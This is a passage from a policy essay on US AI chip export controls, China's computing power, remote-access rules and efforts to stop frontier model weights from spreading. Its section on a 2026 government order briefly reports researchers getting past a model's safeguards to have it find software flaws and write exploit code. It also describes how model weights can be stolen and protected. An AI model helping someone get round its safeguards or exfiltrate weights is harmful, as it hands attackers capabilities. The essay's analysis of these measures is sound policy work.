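In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also tried to control where chips went in the rest of the world. Its AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 18 allies would have had easy access to chips, most other countries could have bought limited amounts, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would have remained shut out. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the Framework, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.

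Allowing sales of the H200 was a bigger reversal, because it computes more than six times as fast as the H20. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that China could buy at most half as many chips as were sold in the United States, with up to 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Sellers also had to have an independent laboratory test every shipment, and applicants had to list any remote users from China and several other countries.

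Even with these generous limits, Nvidia sold few chips to China. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. By then Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

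### The rules in December 2026

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or any other country under an American arms embargo, more than 20 in all. They also need one to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in such a country, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to remind companies in May 2026 that it still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains.

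Until November, Chinese companies had an easy legal way around this. A Chinese company couldn't buy restricted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)).

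A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a more specific aim from the rule itself, to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models.

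The rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't stay below the limit by splitting a large cluster between linked sites.

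DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score as the H100. Training it on 760 chips would have taken five months. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run experiments or serve a modest number of customers, but training a frontier model on rented chips would be extremely slow.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling. Sales to qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt. The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its controls on model weights. It is an interim rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments, and the government may still change it.

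Congress may expand the controls. In July 2026 a Senate committee advanced a defence bill with provisions to track chips, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and let Congress block individual licences (Forkast).

### From a missing chip to a slower model

A developer that is short of chips has to cut back on training, experiments or serving customers, but it can choose which suffers most.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the compute of OpenAI, a leading AI developer, at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 chip. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half to serve around a billion users, or roughly 1,200 users per H100-equivalent used for serving.

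Suppose that two developers, one with a million H100s and the other with 100,000, divide their chips in the same way. The new model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, each experiment is a thousandth of that size, and chips run at 40% of their top speed. The numbers of chips are invented, but the speeds are realistic:

| Use of chips | With 1 million H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Half serve customers, at 1,000 users per chip | 500 million users | 50 million users |
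| A quarter train the new model | 12 days | 116 days |
| A quarter run experiments | 2,600 a month | 260 a month |

The smaller developer can finish training in 29 days if it uses all its chips, but that leaves none for customers or experiments. If the run failed, it would lose a month, while the larger developer would lose 12 days and keep working on everything else. The smaller developer can still occasionally produce an excellent model, but its research is slower, so it needs to borrow more ideas or choose its experiments better. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a developer with a tenth of the chips does research about a third as fast.

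The effect of the controls also depends on which chips Chinese buyers can still get. The H800's slow links made training somewhat harder, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. The H20 is poor at training but quite good at answering users, because answering depends heavily on memory. The 2023 rule therefore restricted China's training of AI more than its use of AI until the US government stopped H20 sales as well.

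### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate adds up purchases of chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The American share must be higher than 71%, since that figure excludes xAI and the smaller American cloud firms.

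China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on smuggling. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's compute (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*), which implies a total of around 2 million H100 equivalents, or 10% of the world's. If the rest of China's compute is held fixed, the smuggling range means the total could be from 1.6 million to 2.9 million, or 8% to 15% of the world's.

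| Quantity, through 2025 unless stated | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World | About 20 million |
| Google | About 5 million |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| In China, including smuggled chips | About 2 million |
| Smuggled into China | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Rented by Chinese companies from cloud providers (2026 estimate) | 670,000 to 9 million |

By these estimates, one American company was using almost as much compute as there was in the whole of China.

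Trade records are further evidence that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server, the difference would pay for around 90,000 chips. That is well below Epoch's lowest estimate, but Malaysia is only one route, and smugglers don't always declare their goods to Chinese customs either.

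The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. At OpenAI's ratio of computing to power, this would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis published its figure in December 2026, so it probably includes chips that arrived after the period Epoch's estimate covers.

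Much less is known about rented compute, because cloud companies don't publish who uses it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount available to Chinese companies between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top figure is an upper bound rather than a plausible estimate, but even the bottom one would add a third to the compute inside China. The US government doesn't seem to know the figure either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs to make cloud companies identify their customers in order to enforce its own rules.

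H100-equivalents also measure only computing speed, so a chip with slow memory, poor links to other chips or unreliable software counts as much as an equally fast chip without those problems. This probably overstates the computing capacity of China, which has more Huawei chips and modified Nvidia chips than any other country.

### How many chips China makes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits with older machines in more steps, which is slower and spoils more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. According to press reports that September, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has roughly 80% of the H100's computing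 speed, so these figures amount to about 160,000 and 480,000 H100-equivalents.

Some of Huawei's chip supply came from Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for companies secretly acting for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C chip contains two of these processors, so that was enough for about a million 910Cs. Counts of Huawei's sales in 2025 can therefore overstate what Chinese factories could produce.

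Memory may limit China's production of AI chips more than processors do. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The leading suppliers are in South Korea and the United States, and American rules have restricted sales to China since the end of 2024. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about two million stacks in 2026. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so CXMT's output would be enough for about 250,000 chips, less than half the number Huawei reportedly plans to make. Huawei would have to get the rest of the memory from its stockpile or from the memory it has been developing itself.

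These are all forecasts from 2025, and the outcome could be quite different. But even if Huawei met its full production plan for 2026, it would make less than a tenth of what Google already had at the end of 2025.

### Signs that the controls hurt

Chinese developers have said repeatedly that they are short of chips. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) of the think tank CNAS quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to its next generation of research, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's. He gave Chinese companies a less than 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five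 years. A developer that is behind has a reason to blame a lack of chips, but Lin's complaint closely matches the trade-off between serving customers and running experiments.

Chinese companies' behaviour is more convincing evidence that they can't buy enough good chips at home. Smuggled chips come without a warranty or official support, and renting chips abroad means sending data and engineers' work to another country. Companies would have little reason to accept either if the domestic supply were good enough. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips in 2025, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training.

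The gap in compute is also evidence, but weaker. American companies' share of global compute grew in 2024 and 2025 partly because they spent far more than anyone else. Chinese companies would have had a smaller share than American ones even without controls, since the leading American developers have much larger revenues and can raise more money.

Egan predicted in July 2025 that China's lag should widen as the chip controls took hold. In November 2026, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chip systems and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be only slightly above the current range of three to eight months. Even if the forecast comes true, we won't know how much of the change to attribute to chip controls, because Ahmed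 names several causes.

### Signs that they don't, or that they backfire

When the controls began, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead. By July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Neither figure is reliable enough to show that the controls failed badly. The three-year estimate was a guess, and a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 only 14 months after GPT-4's release. The estimate of weeks doesn't match broader tests, which put Moonshot's model three or four months behind. Still, China has stayed within months of the frontier for four years, which few supporters of the controls would have predicted.

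Egan thinks DeepSeek's R1 was consistent with the usual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, though many people took it as proof that a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Once a developer publishes an efficient method, rivals with more chips can use it too, so the method alone doesn't close the gap.

Domestic chips are a more serious problem for the controls. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips and released in June 2026. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can now complete a large training run without Nvidia chips, which DeepSeek had failed to do a year earlier. By the end of June, it was one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between models, but its popularity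 there owes a lot to price and doesn't prove that it is close to the frontier.

Critics argue that the controls helped China's chip industry by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. They are probably partly right, but Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls, and has put close to $100 billion into the industry through it. Beijing would have tried to replace American chips anyway, and the restrictions on chipmaking equipment make that harder.

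Beijing's own import limits also complicate the argument. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so letting them in would have increased the compute inside China by about 30% over its level at the end of 2025. Reuters's figure may be too high. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter, and in July Kessler had said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Still, Chinese companies' current shortage of chips is partly due to their own government and not only to Washington.

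Renting chips was the largest legal gap in the controls. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 700,000 H100s for a year, which is close to the low estimate of what Chinese companies could have been renting. Contracts often last several years, so the number of chips may be smaller. But if Chinese developers were renting on anything like this scale, China's progress up to late 2026 took place under controls that had a large gap, and complete controls might have slowed it more.

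### The missing comparison

We can't measure the effect of the controls directly, because we can't observe how China would have progressed without them. The next best option would be to compare its progress before and after the controls began in October 2022, but there is no usable measurement from before then. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for Chinese models only covers 2023 onward.

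Gan's model shows why a steady lag can't settle the question. With a for the speed of the follower's own research, d for the share of the gap it borrows each month and v for the leader's speed, the lag in months settles at

(1 − a/v) / d.

Many combinations of a and d give the same answer. The following three cases use invented numbers, chosen to give the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models:

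| Case | Own research, as a share of the leader's speed (a/v) | Share of the gap borrowed each month (d) | Lag with controls | Lag without controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls do nothing | 30% | 10% | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Chinese research has improved, but controls hold it back | 30% (65% without controls) | 10% | 7.0 months | 3.5 months |
| Borrowing has become easier, but controls slow research | 12.5% (30% without controls) | 12.5% | 7.0 months | 5.6 months |

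Model releases alone can't show whether the chip controls doubled China's lag to seven months or had no effect on it. After 2022, Chinese companies hired more researchers and spent more, open-weight models gave everyone a better starting point, and distillation became common. These changes should have helped China catch up faster, so the roughly level lag could mean that something was holding it back. It could equally mean that the frontier became harder to reach for reasons unrelated to chips, such as American developers' greater secrecy.

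Comparing Chinese developers with others behind the frontier gives a rough idea of how much chip controls have slowed China. Of the models released in April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind the frontier and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about five. The chip shortage would explain the three-month gap if access to chips were the only difference between the two companies, but they differ in many other ways, and Meta is much richer. France and Israel can buy American chips far more easily than China can, yet they are no closer to the frontier than China is, so access to chips clearly isn't enough on its own.

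### What would settle it

Better data could separate the two explanations, and some of it already exists inside companies:

| What to measure | If controls slow China down | If they make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Price of renting the same chip in China and elsewhere | Much higher in China | About the same |
| Compute and lag of each Chinese developer | Developers with more compute have shorter lags | Little relationship |
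| Chinese developers' split between customers and research | Research gets squeezed as customers increase | Research grows along with use |
| Models that developers train after February 2027 | Companies that rented abroad fall behind those that didn't | Both groups change by the same amount |

None of these tests is perfect. Beijing's import restrictions also raise the price of chips inside China, so a price difference would show that chips were scarce but not which government was responsible. Developers with more compute may also have better engineers, because well-funded developers can afford both.

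The November rule is the most promising test because it cut access to compute on a known date and should have affected some companies much more than others. However, it coincided with the stronger safeguards against distillation. Comparing progress across subjects might help separate the two effects, since a chip shortage should also slow work that needs a lot of trial and error but no teacher model, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics.

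AIAIAI.FYI also reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may train their models at home and serve customers from data centres overseas. If they do, the controls' effect on new models would depend on how many good chips the companies already have in China. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know where each company trained its earlier models, and companies that relied on smuggled or rented chips are unlikely to publish that.

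### Why the effect may come late

Chips last for years, so a ban on new sales doesn't take away the chips a buyer already has. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and those chips can keep working. The ban puts these companies at a disadvantage only as the leader adds newer and faster chips.

Suppose two developers start with equal compute, but the leader's compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the follower's doubles. After one year the leader has twice as much, which a clever follower might well overcome. After three years it has eight times as much, and by Gan's square-root rule its research is 2.8 times as fast. A study of the first year or two would therefore probably find little effect from chip controls.

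The first models to show the full effect of the November rule will probably appear in the second half of 2027. Existing customers can keep renting until the February 2027 deadline, and a developer that starts training on fewer chips after that won't release the model for several months. A short lag before the second half of 2027 is therefore poor evidence that the rule has failed.

Chip controls may also limit how much China can use AI more than they limit how capable its best models are. A company needs a large number of chips for a few months to train a model, but it needs more chips for every additional customer, for as long as it serves them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A country could therefore have a small share of the world's chips and still concentrate enough of them in one company to stay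 near the frontier.

In February 2025, within weeks of releasing R1, DeepSeek was so short of server capacity that it had to stop customers from adding credit to their accounts. Its model was about four months behind the frontier, but it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay for it. Publishing the weights gets around part of the problem, because companies in other countries can run Chinese models on their own chips. Within a year of their release, Xiaomi's models accounted for almost a fifth of the text that OpenRouter handled. Publishing weights makes Chinese models more widely used abroad, but it doesn't give Chinese factories, laboratories or the army any more computing power at home.

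## What can be done to keep model weights from spreading

Chip controls can leave a country with too few chips to train a frontier model, but running a trained model takes far fewer. Anyone who gets the weights can skip the training.

Model weights cost a lot to produce but little to copy, and they cannot be recalled once copies have spread. Kimi K3's weights, at 2.8 terabytes, would take about six hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection.

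Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes at least 35 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. They would cost about $1.2 million to buy, or $70 an hour to rent at $2 a chip, which even a small criminal group could afford.

Governments have tried to control exports of model weights, and developers try to prevent theft. But most of the capable weights now in circulation were published by their developers.

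### The export rule on weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced the first American export control on model weights. It created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It explained that storing weights abroad carries some risk, even in an allied country, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

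Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), every application would have faced a presumption of denial. Companies from the 18 favoured allies could have used an exception instead. The rule put no new limits on foreign customers using the models over the internet.

The classification covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each token passed through 37 billion of its weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total was

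6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 3% of the threshold. Better algorithms would also have eroded the threshold, as they do any limit on training compute. At Scharre's rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations two years later.

Open-weight models were exempt because the Bureau judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. An American developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them for the whole world.

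The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal them. Control of a closed model would have lapsed once an open one overtook it. With open models only months behind, the rule could have protected a lead for a while but couldn't have permanently kept a capability from spreading.

Companies never had to comply with the Framework because the Trump administration chose not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The classification remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the new rule on rented computing removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. That rule controls remote access to chips but contains no equivalent control for weights. By then the government had already tried a different approach, restricting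 who could use a model whose weights had never left the company.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. The general public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while selected partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, and used it to defend computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

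Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not rely on 4E091, which still formally existed.

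The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. It has done so fairly often to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

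It was also unclear whether using a model counted as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on all access to it. Weights fit export law best, but a control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The Commerce Department had long held that remote use was not an export, and a bill to change this was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

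The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every other model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order withheld capabilities that anyone could get from a Chinese model.

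Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, which rests on a single source. Officials may have worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could distil it. Cutting off access would make more sense as a response to that, although a worldwide ban would still be blunt.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either version (Cyber Security News, 2026), and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,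 calls the settlement a fragile truce.

The government's order got a frontier model withdrawn worldwide in a few hours, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. But the order also gave foreign customers a good reason to want weights of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares their situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others GPS, so Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

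Two Washington think tanks expected the order to help Chinese developers. CEPA wrote that European and Asian customers were looking for more predictable suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* said countries would probably turn to Chinese models. They may be right, but Chinese models were already popular because they were cheap, so it would be hard to tell how many customers the order drove away.

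Since June, the government has relied mainly on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. On 26 June, a second American developer launched its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. Such arrangements can delay access to a dangerous capability without a formal ban if the developer agrees and nobody else publishes an equivalent.

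### Protecting weights from theft

Withholding a model also requires keeping the file safe. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND. Each level should stop attackers with roughly the resources shown:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
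| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

A report co-written by the chief executive of the security company Irregular identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack on model weights, according to the company's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer has to guard against all of them because an attacker needs only one to work. The report's main advice is to keep few copies of the weights, store them on closely monitored systems, and give few people access.

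Model weights are large files, so limiting outgoing data can slow their theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it limits how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits a second, a file as large as Kimi K3's would take 26 days to leave, compared with about six hours at one gigabit a second. The security team would have much longer to notice the theft. A cap is harder to set on computers that serve customers because they have to send out so much data. A thousand tokens a day for each of a billion users comes to about four terabytes a day, more than the size of the weights.

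Developers seldom publish which of the five levels they meet. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. That is one person's guess, but it fits Anthropic's 2025 description of its own protections, which covered criminals and corporate spies but not states that specifically target the company. If other developers are in a similar position, current security is weakest against the rival states that export controls are mainly aimed at.

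Reaching SL5 would be expensive and would slow research, since engineers work faster when they have easy access to the model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* says that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt, but that security teams are trying not to delay development. A company that slows down for security may lose customers to one that doesn't, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. This is a good argument for the government to require the higher security levels or help pay for them.

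The confirmed leaks so far have been fairly small. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A year later Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the weights leaked through people who were allowed to have them.

No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, and neither the thief nor the developer has much reason to announce the theft. The report about Mythos concerned access to the running model, not to its weights.

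A stolen frontier model would give China a few months of progress, and Chinese engineers could also study its hidden reasoning and distil it without limits. Criminals would gain more from a stolen model if it could do something no open model could, as was true of Mythos Preview for about five months. Strong security matters most during such a period, and much less once a similar model is free to download.

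### Why one publisher is enough

Most of the frontier Chinese models known to outsiders are open-weight, and their developers have business reasons for this. Open weights let other companies serve some of a developer's users, which helps if the developer is short of chips, as DeepSeek was in early 2025. Foreign businesses that would never send their data to China can run a Chinese model on their own servers. Free models also bring a developer attention and help it recruit.

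A developer that trails the leader loses less by publishing its weights than the leader would, because customers who want the best model will pay someone else anyway. A Chinese developer that took the lead might therefore stop publishing. For now, the best open-weight models match closed models that are roughly three to eight months old.

The date on which a capability becomes public depends on whichever developer publishes first:

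T = the smallest value of (t + h) among all developers,

where t is the month in which a developer reaches the capability and h is how long it waits before publishing. For a developer that never publishes, h is infinite.

In an invented example, two American developers reach a dangerous capability in months 0 and 2 and keep it closed. Three Chinese developers reach it in months 5, 6 and 9 and publish immediately, so the public gets it in month 5. If the first Chinese developer holds back, the public gets it only one month later. If the second does too, the public gets it in month 9. The capability stays out of public hands only if all five developers hold back.

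The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back from publishing their weights. If ten developers could publish and each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This assumes that they decide independently, which Chinese developers may not be free to do. Beijing could order all Chinese developers to stop at once, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that the misuse of Chinese models against Chinese interests might lead it to do so.

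In one scenario from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, such a crisis starts when Z.ai publishes a fictional model, GLM 6, with no special precautions. Within days, security researchers discover that it can find unknown software flaws as well as Mythos can, and they rush to warn officials in both countries. The release of Z.ai's real GLM-5.3 was a milder version of this scenario, and it didn't stop other Chinese developers from publishing weights. Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later.

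Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading and should concentrate on regulating it at home. They are probably right about capabilities that Chinese developers already have or will have soon. But when only one or two companies have a capability and keep it closed, everyone else still has some months before it spreads.

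### Can a developer publish a safer model?

A developer could also publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

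The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its improvement over Kimi K3. On CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, the improvement from 33% to 90.5% success was about 515 points. The drop to 81% lost about 140 of those points, a little over a quarter. Moonshot announced the two models 14 weeks apart, so at that pace it gave up about four weeks of progress in hacking.

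How much this hinders an attacker depends on why the model fails. If its failures are random, the attacker can try again and would need only about 12% more attempts on average. If it always fails at the same tasks, the removal has blocked roughly one task in ten, which would hinder the attacker more.

The effect was probably small because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Repairing software requires understanding how it fails, and Moonshot's customers want a model that can repair software. Moonshot could have removed more, but at some point that would have made its product worse.

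The method seems to work better for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of some small models. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text was not very effective at teaching the models the subject, but they could use the information when it was in the prompt. Public writing about hacking is plentiful, so anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro could put any missing material in the prompt or train the model on it.

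Waiting longer before publishing weights might do more good. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint test of its hacking ability on 23 July, which left defenders only four days to act on the result. If Moonshot had sold access for three months before publishing the weights, it could have watched for misuse and blocked it, and software companies could have used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software first.

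### Countries without their own compute

Any limit on open weights would also affect people who don't intend to misuse them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Nearly every other country has to choose between renting a foreign company's model and running a published one. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. With published weights, a hospital or ministry can keep its data in its own country and continue working whatever the US government decides.

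A country needs chips to make much use of model weights. At about 1,000 users per H100, a chatbot for ten million people would need 10,000 H100s, which would cost around $350 million. Many poorer countries would have to rent the chips instead, often from American companies that the US government could order to stop serving them. These are fair objections to running a national chatbot on open weights, but weaker ones for a ministry that can manage with a few dozen chips. Even a country that rents can move an open model from one cloud company to another.

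The stronger reply is that attackers get the same weights. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware attack on its government. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that organisations with old systems and small budgets will face better-equipped attackers while being least able to adopt AI defences. Publishing a model with strong hacking skills could therefore do the most damage in some of the countries that open weights are supposed to help.

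Much of what a poorer country would want from AI, such as translation, teaching or help with paperwork, doesn't require the newest model. Such a country would lose fairly little if developers delayed publishing a few unusually dangerous models by some months, but a general ban on open weights would do it a lot of harm. The delay would be easier to accept if the country could count on using closed models in the meantime. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, but after June 2026 an American guarantee would need to be legally binding for other countries to rely on it.

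## What the lag means for nonproliferation policy

Postponing the release of a dangerous model helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Policy researchers disagree about how to use it, and each of their plans assumes something about how fast capabilities spread. One group wants to turn the delay into a lasting barrier against terrorists, and another mainly wants to keep the United States ahead of China. Others would use the time to build defences, and still others think governments should stop trying to deny access and instead make society harder to damage.

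### A lasting barrier against terrorists

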